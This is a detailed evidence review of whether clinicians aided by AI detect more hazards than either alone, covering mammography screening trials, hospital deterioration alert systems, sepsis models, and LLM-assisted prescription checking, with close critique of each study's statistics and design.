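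Interval cancers are a clearer test because they count harm that became apparent. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method as no worse if the increase could not plausibly exceed 20%, and the result only just met that limit. It shows that replacing much of the second reading with software did not cause a large rise in missed cancers, but whether it reduced them is still uncertain.

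The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or locally advanced ones (38 against 48), though the researchers present these counts as descriptive only. AJMC (2026), a US health-care news outlet, notes that the trial covered one country and one screening round, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results.

### The German "safety net"

PRAIM, a study inside Germany's national screening programme, is larger and less tightly controlled. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use viewing software with AI for that examination. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used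 the AI software.

The software tagged about 57% of all examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist and set a "safety net" for a small number of others. The radiologist first read the images without any hint. If they found nothing suspicious in an examination the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert appeared and marked the place on the image. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert.

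In the AI group, the safety net could have alerted radiologists in 3,959 examinations and did so in 2,233. In the rest, the radiologist had already seen something suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, about half, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. At least one alert in 11 was therefore correct, and 38% of the women recalled because of an accepted alert had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women recalled in the AI group.

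The second radiologist might have flagged some of these 204 cancers independently, so Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate slightly when they write that the cancers would otherwise have been missed. Still, 204 cancers come to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the difference between the whole groups. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar.

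The result depends heavily on that adjustment. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. The AI group therefore had easier cases. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). The researchers changed their planned analysis, tested the new method on simulated data and ran a placebo check, which found almost no difference where there should have been none. These checks make the result credible, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed them. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software.

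Most of the extra detections were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. The rate of ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive. Eisemann and colleagues expected two to three years of follow-up to show whether the German programme had fewer interval cancers. The same follow-up should show how many of the roughly 1,150 rejected alerts were right.

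### No AI-alone arm in either

Neither MASAI nor PRAIM measured the AI alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, the Swedish study, and two did in PRAIM, the German one. The studies can therefore show that radiologists with AI do better than radiologists alone (augmentation), but not that they also do better than AI alone (complementarity).

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the comparison group's, and the recall rate 15% lower. Detection would have changed little because radiologists found only 20 cancers, about 1% of the AI group's total, among the 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. The calculation doesn't describe the AI working alone either, because radiologists would still have read all the remaining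 examinations, including the roughly 40% on which the AI had given no confident verdict. PRAIM's method grew out of an analysis of old images by Leibig and colleagues, in which dividing cases between AI and radiologists this way did better than either alone. A known weakness of studies of old images is that nobody gave further tests to the women whom only the AI would have flagged.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* provides further indirect evidence. It applied the software version used in MASAI and a newer version to past examinations.

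| Share of cancers given the highest risk score | Version used in MASAI | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening had found | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The software gave its highest score to nearly half of the cancers that screening had missed, which suggests that it and the radiologists miss partly different cancers. These figures are not detection rates, because a top score is only a warning (in MASAI it brought in a second radiologist). The newer version agreed with the radiologists more often on cancers they had found but was no better on those they had missed. A vendor could fairly advertise it as more sensitive, even though the radiologist and the software together might find no more cancers than before.

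### When radiologists gave the AI too little weight

A randomised experiment with 227 radiologists had much less favourable results. Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, summarise a talk about it by the radiology AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar. The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists at ranking diseased cases above healthy ones, and 90% of them on how close their stated probabilities were to the truth, so it should have helped most of them.

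In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve diagnostic quality on average. One cause was **automation neglect**, which means giving correct AI advice less weight than its accuracy deserves.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20% and the AI puts it at 80%. If the AI's record justifies giving its estimate twice the weight of the radiologist's, the combined estimate is 60%, and the patient gets treatment. A radiologist who gives the AI only a quarter of the weight arrives at 35% and sends the patient home. That radiologist has used the AI's advice and may honestly report trusting it. Strong and colleagues found that 57 of their 140 studies measured trust, and that 41 of those relied mainly on clinicians' own reports, which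 can't show whether clinicians gave the AI the weight it deserved.

Automation neglect can't be the whole explanation, because someone who moves even slightly towards a better estimate should end up closer to the truth on average. Agarwal and colleagues found that practising radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. This is the error that Amin and colleagues modelled formally.

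Neglect of AI advice seems to be common but not universal. The radiologists who read the knee scans clearly showed it, and the kidney specialists who held on to wrong diagnoses probably did too. The endoscopists, who followed the AI far more readily, did not. A hospital therefore can't assume that its staff trust AI too little or too much. Training that urges nurses to trust an early warning system more would help on a ward that neglects its warnings, but do harm on a ward that already follows them blindly.

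One plausible reason AI helped in breast screening but not here is that the screening programmes relied less on radiologists' judgement about the AI. In MASAI, software decided how many people would read each image. In PRAIM, the safety net sent the radiologist back to look again at a particular spot. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which the radiologists could not see the AI's results and any examination above a set risk score went to a joint review, even if both radiologists had passed it. Two radiologists plus the AI found more cancers than two radiologists alone. The AI's finds could not be lost because one reader gave them too little weight, though the doctors at the joint review could still dismiss them. Rajpurkar proposes showing AI advice only in selected cases.

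### From images to wards

In breast screening, as in hazard detection, the target is rare, which is not the case in many reading experiments. PRAIM's safety net shows that an alert can be wrong about nine times in ten and still be useful. Radiologists took a median of 99 seconds to read examinations with a safety-net alert, against 30 seconds for untagged ones, and reading images was their only task. A ward nurse who gets an alert of the same quality has to leave another patient to check it.

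In screening, a radiologist looks at every image, so software can add only what the radiologist missed. On a ward, hours may pass without anyone looking at a patient, and software could find hazards in that time, so the possible gain may be larger than in imaging. A nurse can also contribute more than a radiologist, because a mammogram contains most of the information that the clinician and the software need, while a patient's record does not. Even so, staff may not act on what the software finds.

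The follow-up used in cancer screening is also much harder to reproduce for safety events. Biopsies confirm the cancers found at screening, and later diagnoses reveal many that it missed, but safety events often have no such confirmation. Even with that confirmation and more than 100,000 women, MASAI could not establish that interval cancers fell. A single hospital would find it much harder to show fewer deaths or cardiac arrests after installing an early warning system.

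Screening programmes also have a fixed response to a suspicious finding. Doctors discuss it, decide whether to recall the woman, and order tests that confirm or rule out cancer within weeks. Much of the AI's benefit may depend on this routine, which filters out false alarms before they reach the patient. Hospital wards may find it hard to do the same at night, when few have a colleague free to give a second opinion.

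For these reasons the imaging results transfer best to work that resembles reading a stack of images. A pharmacist checking a queue of prescriptions sees one order at a time, has the relevant data on the same screen and can reconsider an order before the patient takes the drug. An alert modelled on PRAIM's, which appears only after the pharmacist has approved an order that the software rates as dangerous, would be easy to build and test. Reviewers who search old records for unreported harm work in a similar way, without the time pressure. Colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths while the doctor is still looking, is closer to the pace of a ward. A pragmatic randomised trial in colonoscopy, cited by Margondai, Rader and colleagues in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found no gain in detection. For patients who deteriorate overnight, the imaging studies are weak evidence in either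 direction, and the relevant studies are those on live wards.

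## Do AI alerts help ward staff catch deteriorating patients, and why are alerts ignored?

Researchers who test AI on live wards mostly test early warning systems, and they mostly count deaths, emergency calls and transfers to intensive care. Those outcomes come after several steps, from charting a measurement to treating the patient, and an alert can fail to help at any step.

### From a charted pulse to a treated patient

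An AI alert can only use what someone has recorded about the patient. The Hospitalist, a magazine for US hospital doctors, describes the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) as the most frequently used system of its kind. Epic Systems builds the index into its patient record software, which many American hospitals use. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, writes that the index uses 31 items, including vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age, and recalculates its score every 15 minutes. But if the last recorded blood pressure is five hours old, the software has recalculated the score 20 times using that same reading.

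The EDI estimates whether a patient will need a rapid response team (critical-care staff who come to the ward when called), move to intensive care, suffer a cardiac arrest or die. The first two happen only if a clinician notices the patient. In the records that trained the model, a patient who got worse unnoticed and then recovered looks the same as one who was never in danger. The model therefore learns partly to predict which patients clinicians already catch, which increases the overlap between the patients it flags and those they notice. Hospitals can't easily check how large this effect is, because Epic has not published the model's structure or training, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*.

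Each hospital then picks the score that triggers an alert and decides who receives it. The alert may be a coloured icon that staff see only when they open the patient list, or a phone notification that interrupts whoever is carrying the phone. After an alert, someone has to go to the bedside, work out what is wrong and start treatment, and there may be no intensive-care bed free.

Patients are lost at each step between deterioration and treatment, and these losses multiply. In an invented example with 100 deteriorating patients, the record is up to date for 95, and the software flags 80% of those (76). Someone sees the alert in time for 90% of the flagged patients (68), goes to the bedside for 70% of those (48), and starts the right treatment in time for 80% of the patients visited (38). Raising the software's sensitivity by ten points would help about 5 more patients, and so would raising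 the share of visits by ten points. Vendors compete on sensitivity, while the share of visits depends on the ward. The nurse would have caught some of the 38 without the alert.

Most wards already have a simple way to detect deterioration, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), in which nurses add up points for abnormal vital signs. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a comparison of NEWS with a machine-learning model that also used laboratory values and medical history, based on 2,080,765 past encounters at 15 Danish hospitals. The model correctly identified at most 1.9 more patients per 10,000 who would die within 24 hours. The gain was 78.1 per 10,000 among patients whose NEWS was 7 or higher, and 0.9 among those scoring 4 or lower. It was therefore largest among patients whom NEWS had already marked as very sick, and whom nurses are presumably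 watching most closely. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six scores on ward patients at seven Yale hospitals. NEWS, which is free and can be added up by hand, was slightly better than the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) at distinguishing patients who would deteriorate from those who would not.

### CONCERN, a system that reads nurses' worry

The best randomised evidence comes from CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses), software that looks for signs in the patient's record that a nurse is worried. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives two examples. A nurse may check a patient's vital signs every two hours when the unit's policy requires checks only every six. Or she may withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because a patient whose pulse is usually about 90 is hovering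 around 60. In either case, the patient's vital signs may not be abnormal enough to trigger an ordinary alarm.

Nurses often notice such changes before the vital signs move much, but other staff seldom learn of it. Nurses write their concerns in places colleagues rarely open, such as comments on the vital-signs chart, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. Every hour, CONCERN turns the previous 24 hours of charting into a green, yellow or red icon next to the patient's name on the list that nurses, doctors and other prescribers see when they log in. The icon makes no sound, and staff can open it to see which factors led to the score.

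In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested CONCERN in two health systems in the north-eastern United States, each with one academic and one community hospital. They randomly assigned 74 units, including intensive-care units, half to display the CONCERN icon and half to carry on as usual. Each health system took part for a year, the first from October 2020 and the second from October 2021. The analysis covered 60,893 adult hospital stays of more than 24 hours, excluding patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders.

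| | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Cardiac arrests | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.08) |

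The risk of death was 35.6% lower on units with CONCERN. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises new studies for doctors, gives the unadjusted death rates as 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was slightly less common, and the difference in cardiac arrests could be due to chance. Readmissions within 30 days were about the same. The paper's abstract reports an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but its ratio of 0.914 and its average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours both give a reduction of 8.6%.

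The 35.6% fall in deaths needs more careful reading than the summaries give it, because it covers only deaths that came before any recorded sepsis, arrest or unplanned transfer. The total number of deaths in hospital may have fallen by less. In each group, the deaths, arrests, sepsis cases and transfers in the table, plus the patients who left hospital alive without any of these (30,754 and 25,521), add up exactly to the number of stays, so each stay is counted once, under whatever happened first. For example, a patient who moved to intensive care and died there a week later counts as a transfer.

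The adjusted ratios imply that the CONCERN units had about 100 fewer of these deaths than expected and about 100 more transfers. The extra transfers could explain the whole fall in deaths only if nearly all of those patients later died, which is unlikely. The narrow definition also suits the question of detection, because staff are much more likely to have overlooked a patient who dies on an ordinary ward before anyone has recorded sepsis or arranged a transfer than one who dies after two weeks of intensive care.

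Other features of the design leave room for doubt:

- Patients moved between units during their stay, so the researchers credited each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. A patient whom CONCERN flagged on one ward could die on another that did not display it, and the death would count against usual care.
- By chance, 12 of the 21 intensive-care units landed in the usual-care group. The analysis adjusted for whether a patient was in intensive care, but not for how sick the patients in each of those units were.
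- The researchers excluded patients whose order not to resuscitate came before any of the outcomes. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders sooner, more dying patients would have dropped out of the CONCERN group's count.

The original protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, included a plan to follow outcomes over time, starting six months before the software was introduced. The researchers dropped the earlier six months because so many patients moved between units. Those data would have shown whether the units assigned CONCERN already had fewer deaths. Randomisation makes a large difference unlikely, but with 37 units in each group it doesn't rule one out. The trial also took place in urban hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic.

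CONCERN could not be usefully tested without clinicians, because its icon stays green if nurses notice nothing and chart nothing unusual. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes Rossetti, who led the trial, as saying that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert judgement. A nurse may have spotted a hazard that the doctor who can order treatment doesn't know about, and counting clinicians as a single detector misses this. CONCERN seems to help mainly by carrying that knowledge from nurse to doctor. Its signal might weaken if a hospital made everyone chart every two hours, because extra checks would no longer mean that anyone was worried.

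The rise in transfers suggests that doctors acted on the icon, but it also increases demand for intensive care. Liu, a clinician who reviewed the trial, advises hospitals to add intensive-care capacity before they install such a system.

### The Epic index at eleven hospitals

Most hospitals that want an early warning system will use the one already in their records software. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, introduced the EDI at its main academic hospital and then at ten others, and Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published the results in NEJM AI in 2026. Among the 23,132 patients whose score reached the highest band, above 60, the in-hospital death rate was 23.1% before the EDI was introduced and 18.6% afterwards. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps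 Detect Patients*.

Pennic treats an 18% fall in the odds of death as an 18% fall in deaths. From a starting death rate of 23.1%, that fall in the odds lowers the rate to about 19.8%, or roughly 14% fewer deaths. The unadjusted figures give a 24% fall in the odds, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences between the patients before and after.

When a patient's score entered the top band, the software messaged the rapid response team's phones directly. The hospital chose to alert the team rather than the bedside nurse or the patient's own doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Pennic takes this as proof that earlier visits kept patients from needing intensive care. It could equally mean that many of the extra visits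 were to patients who would not have needed intensive care anyway.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra visits can't explain the whole fall in deaths. There were about 12 more rapid response calls per 100 high-risk stays and, after adjustment, about 3 fewer deaths. If the calls alone had caused the improvement, one in every four extra visits would have saved a life, which is far more than expected. Some patients who would have been visited anyway were probably seen sooner, which may also have helped. Hospitals were also training staff and, according to Becker's, finishing the move to Epic's records system, which was due to end in October 2024. Patients who scored just below 60 in the same years are the natural comparison, because the team got no message about them. If their death rate fell as much, better care in general would be the likelier cause.

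Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, claims only an association and rates the evidence as level 2, or "good". The investigators credit the whole intervention. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, told Rutgers Health that the benefit came from the partnership around the algorithm, not from the algorithm.

### Stanford, Mount Sinai and the older trials

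*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covers 9,938 patients on four general medical units at Stanford in 2021 and 2022. When a patient's EDI reached 65, nurses and doctors received an alert and followed an agreed routine for assessing the patient together. A patient who scores 66 is hardly sicker than one who scores 64, but only the first triggers an alert, so a marked difference in their outcomes is good evidence that the alert and the routine caused it. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

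The share of patients who needed a rapid response call, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the cutoff score of 65 than just below it. The confidence interval was wide, from about 1 to 20 points, because fewer than 1,000 patients scored close enough to the cutoff to count in the main comparison. The result applies to patients whose condition is still ambiguous, for whom an alert ought to matter most. It isn't reliable evidence about a patient who scores 90, whom the nurse has very likely noticed already.

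At Mount Sinai in New York, researchers compared units where staff received alerts from a machine-learning model with units where the model ran but staff did not see its alerts. The study included 2,740 patients on four units and did not randomise them. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that patients in the alert group were 43% more likely to have their care stepped up. They were also more likely to get drugs that support the heart and circulation, and less likely to die within 30 days. The headline of This Week Health's *Real-Time AI Alerts Reduce Patient Deaths by 43%, Mount Sinai Study Finds* wrongly applies the 43% figure to deaths.

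At Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, specially trained nurses at a regional centre review each software alert against the patient's record and contact the hospital's rapid response team only if they think someone should go to the bedside. Kaiser introduced the alert system at all 21 of its Northern California hospitals between 2016 and 2019, and researchers compared patients at hospitals that had it with similar patients at hospitals still waiting for it. Within 30 days of an alert, 15.8% of patients died at hospitals with the system and 20.4% at hospitals without it.

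Two earlier randomised trials in St Louis suggest that alerts without such a routine may not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized*, which ran on eight wards between 2007 and 2011, sent software alerts to the ward's nurse manager. The software identified at-risk patients well, but flagged patients died or moved to intensive care about as often whether or not anyone received the alert. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014), with 571 patients, sent the alerts to a rapid response team instead. Stays were about a day shorter with the alerts, but deaths and transfers again hardly differed. A trial that small could easily have missed a real reduction in deaths.

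### What transfers and deaths reveal about detection

Set next to each other, the newer studies all look like successes, but they don't agree on what success looks like.

| System | Calls and transfers with alerts | Deaths with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Unplanned intensive-care transfers up 25% | First-event deaths down 36% |
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response calls up from 25.3% to 37.5%; transfers about the same | Down from 23.1% to 18.6% |
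| Kaiser Permanente | Intensive-care admissions lower (17.7% against 20.9%) | Lower (15.8% against 20.4%) |
| Stanford | Calls, transfers and arrests together down 10.4 points | Not part of the main outcome |
| Mount Sinai | Stepped-up care 43% more likely | Lower within 30 days |

Rossetti and colleagues interpret more transfers as earlier rescue, while the Stanford researchers count fewer calls and transfers as the benefit. Both can be right, since a prompt visit might prevent one patient's transfer and bring forward another's. But because either a rise or a fall in transfers can be a good result, the number of transfers doesn't measure how many hazards staff detected. Measuring that would require checking, for each flagged patient, whether there was a real problem and whether the nurse already knew about it.

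The closest a ward study can come to testing AI alone is to run the software silently, as Mount Sinai did on its comparison units, and count how many of the patients who later deteriorated it had flagged. That count is imperfect because nurses are still treating the patients, and when a patient recovers under their care, a correct flag looks like a false alarm. Patients on the comparison units who met the standard criteria for deterioration still got a rapid response team, so the comparison was with clinicians using their existing rules.

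CONCERN and the Stanford study therefore give fairly good evidence of augmentation, though only through patients' outcomes, and none of complementarity.

### Sepsis alerts, a cautionary history

One of the few studies to count what an alert added to clinicians' own detection found that the software performed poorly. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model, which hundreds of hospitals were using, on 38,455 hospital stays. The model flagged 18% of the stays but only 33% of the 2,552 with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Most of the patients with sepsis whom it flagged had received timely antibiotics anyway, and only 183 had not.

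Those 183 cases are close to a − b, the hazards that the AI finds and clinicians miss. They make up 7% of the sepsis cases, and the AI flagged 6,971 stays to find them, or 38 for each extra case. A hospital that judged the AI by its sensitivity alone would have expected nearly five times as many.

Johns Hopkins University's TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) did better. In 2022 Adams, Henry and colleagues reported on five hospitals where it monitored about 590,000 patients. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjusting for how sick the patients were. But the study compared prompt responses with slow ones, rather than hospitals with and without the software, and doctors probably respond faster when the sepsis is obvious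 or the ward is quiet.

TREWS also has some of the best figures on how staff respond. In a companion paper from the same group, clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. So clinicians can keep evaluating a system's alerts even when they judge more than half of them to be wrong.

Epic reworked its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Suchi Saria, who led the work on TREWS, now runs Bayesian Health, a company that sells such systems. She argues in *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*, from NEJM AI Grand Rounds, that good results on old records are only a starting point, and that whether a system helps patients depends on live testing, fit with staff routines and adoption by doctors. She has a commercial interest in this view, but the St Louis trials support it.

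### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 2% of patients on a ward are deteriorating, and that a reasonably good alert system flags 80% of them and 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 patients, 20 are deteriorating and the system flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980. Staff receive 114 alerts, of which 16 are real, so the positive predictive value is 14%.

The alerts are even less useful to the nurse, because she already knows about some of the 16 patients. If she has spotted half of them, only 8 of the 114 alerts, or about one in 14, tell her something new. At ten minutes an alert, it takes the ward 19 hours to find those 8 patients. If an alert goes off while she is giving another patient his medicines, and the last dozen were false, it is reasonable for her to finish the medicines first, though this will sometimes be the wrong decision. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*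 describes the same problem with sepsis alerts, which interrupt nurses for patients who plainly don't have sepsis until the nurses tire of them. Prescribers override most drug alerts for the same reason.

Staff therefore ignore alerts partly because of the alerts' poor quality, and urging them to pay more attention won't fix that. A hospital can improve the alerts by raising the threshold or having someone filter them. The figures below are invented except for the first row, which is the example above.

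| Arrangement, per 1,000 patients | Alerts | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 114 | 16 | 14% |
| Higher threshold: 60% sensitivity, 97% specificity | 41 | 12 | 29% |
| First row, after a remote nurse removes 80% of the false alerts and 5% of the real ones | 35 | 15 | 44% |

The higher threshold flags 4 fewer deteriorating patients, but it could still help staff reach more of them. If staff answer only half of the alerts in the first row, they reach 8 deteriorating patients. If they answer nine in ten at the higher threshold because there are fewer alerts, they reach 11. Each hospital has to measure whether its staff would respond that much more, and the 89% response at the TREWS hospitals suggests that response doesn't depend on accuracy alone.

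The arrangement in the third row resembles Kaiser's and keeps nearly all the real alerts. It requires paying remote nurses, who still have to read all 114 alerts. They see only the record, so they may dismiss an alert that seeing the patient would have confirmed.

### What hospitals do to lighten the load

RWJBarnabas found during its pilot that the alerts went off too easily, and adjusted them before extending the system. Pennic reports that it also blocks alerts about patients who are already getting intensive or comfort care, or who have had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert in the previous six hours. This mainly removes alerts about problems staff already know of, so it should cause few new problems to be missed. However, it would also block an alert about a patient whom the rapid response team judged stable and who got worse two hours later.

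The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) limits alerts more bluntly. Its software rechecks each patient every 20 minutes and pages staff if the risk is above the threshold, then sends nothing more about that patient for six hours. The pause cuts the number of pages for a patient who stays above the threshold all day from 72 to at most 4. Here too, staff paged at noon about a mildly unwell patient would get no second page until six, even if the patient became critically ill at two.

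Sending alerts to a rapid response team spares the bedside nurse, who has other patients to look after, but the team doesn't always go. Even after the change at RWJBarnabas, more than 60% of high-risk stays had no rapid response call. Some of those patients were already in intensive care or getting comfort care, so the figure doesn't measure how often staff ignored alerts.

CONCERN showed an icon on a list that staff already open, instead of interrupting them. A false alarm therefore barely disrupts their work, and the icon still seems to have changed what doctors did. But staff see it only when they look at the list, so it is a poor way to alert them that a patient has suddenly stopped breathing.

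Hospitals could also use machine-learning models mainly for the patients they help most. Yesil recommends the model for patients who are already unstable and simple scores for low-risk patients. If 10% of the monitored patients were deteriorating, 47% of alerts from the system in the first row of the table would be correct, instead of 14%. But nurses are already watching the unstable patients, and if a low-risk patient with a normal score slowly got worse, only the simple score and the nurse could catch it.

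## Do clinicians and AI together find more errors in prescriptions and patient records?

Unlike a deteriorating patient, a prescription doesn't change while people study it. Researchers can therefore have a pharmacist, software, and the two together check the same order, then compare each result with an expert panel's verdict. This three-arm comparison is impractical on a live ward. At least two teams have done it with prescriptions, one in Singapore using invented patients and one in Shanghai using real prescriptions.

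### Singapore: 91 errors in 40 invented cases

For *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 cases, each with a clinical note and a list of medication orders, and planted 91 prescribing errors in them. They adapted the errors from their hospital's records of pharmacists' interventions and reported mistakes. The typical patient had 13 medication orders. A panel of experienced pharmacists and doctors set the correct answers and graded how much harm each error could cause.

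Six pharmacists reviewed some cases unaided and others with the output of an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had 90 minutes for each set of seven or eight cases, with at least a day between the two sets. The researchers also scored the LLM's output by itself. An answer counted as correct only if it named the right drug and the right problem, proposed a suitable remedy and posed no danger to the patient.

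| | Pharmacists alone | LLM alone | Pharmacists with LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Recall | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Precision | 52% | 35% | 57% |
| Errors that could cause serious harm, share found | about 44% | 52% | 66% |

Accuracy and recall are the same here because Ong and colleagues defined accuracy as the share of the panel's errors that each arm identified correctly. By the accuracy percentages, pharmacists found about 42 of the 91 errors, the LLM about 46, and pharmacists with the LLM about 55. The precision figures correspond to roughly 39, 86 and 42 false alarms, respectively. Pharmacists with the LLM therefore found about 13 more errors than pharmacists alone, with about 3 more false alarms. They found about 9 more errors than the LLM alone, with about half as many false alarms. If these differences are real, they would be an example of complementarity.

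The trial was too small to show that pharmacists and the LLM together find more errors than either alone. The differences in accuracy between the three arms were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so chance alone would produce differences at least this large more than a third of the time. The trial included only 29 serious errors, of which pharmacists with the LLM found about 19, the LLM alone 15 and pharmacists alone 13.

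The LLM also made pharmacists worse at finding inappropriate doses, a common kind of error. They found 52% without it and 43% with it. Ong and colleagues suggest that the LLM had learned from general text in which dosing advice varies between countries and may be out of date. They had tried using a search step to add relevant passages from the hospital's own drug guidelines to each question, but the LLM's accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. The same step improved the four other LLMs they tested.

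Four of the six pharmacists had only two to five years' experience, and a more senior group might have gained less from the LLM. The errors came from the hospital's records of mistakes that someone had noticed, so the cases probably contain few of the errors that pharmacists habitually overlook, which software could help most with. The LLM dates from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better alone, which would raise the score that a pharmacist and LLM together have to beat.

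### Shanghai: 213 real prescriptions

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, randomly sampled 213 outpatient prescriptions from one hospital. Two supervising pharmacists, who had not seen the other results, judged 62 of them inappropriate. Two junior pharmacists, with one to two years' experience, then reviewed each prescription, one unaided and the other with alerts from Qwen3-14B, a small LLM that ran on the hospital's own server to keep patient data on site.

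| | Pharmacist alone | AI alone | Pharmacist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions found (of 62) | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| False alarms (of 151 appropriate ones) | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 81% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |

The pharmacists and AI together were more accurate than either alone, but they didn't find more hazards. The AI alone found all 62, and the pharmacists wrongly rejected one of them. The pharmacists improved accuracy by removing 10 of the AI's 15 false alarms.

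The AI raised 77 alerts and the pharmacists accepted 66 of them. Those 66 account for all of the pair's 61 real finds and 5 false alarms, so the pharmacists added none of their own, although the instructions allowed them to. In effect, the pair flagged an error only when both the AI and the pharmacist agreed on it.

Reviews took an average of 1.12 minutes with the AI and 2.33 without it, and were faster with the AI for every one of the 213 prescriptions. These times exclude the 15 to 30 seconds the LLM took per prescription, because it ran beforehand. Reviewers saved some of the time by not having to look up drug information. They may also have saved time by glancing only briefly at the 136 prescriptions without an alert, a risk that Liu and colleagues raise. This caused no missed errors in this sample, because none of the 136 was inappropriate.

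The supervisors later rechecked the prescriptions that they had passed but that one of the arms had flagged, and judged three of them inappropriate. The pharmacists had flagged all three, both with and without the AI. So three of the five "false alarms" from the pharmacists and AI together were real errors, and the reference standard, though careful, had missed nearly 5% of the errors now known.

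It is uncertain whether the result would hold at other hospitals. In 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis, which can mean that the drug was wrong or perhaps that the diagnosis field was incomplete. None of the 62 involved a dangerous drug interaction, and the software had no access to test results or allergies. Errors were also common in the sample, and Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate, the AI's positive predictive value would fall from about 80% to 35%. They also cite the Singapore trial as finding that the combination detected significantly more than either party alone, but the trial's p value contradicts this.

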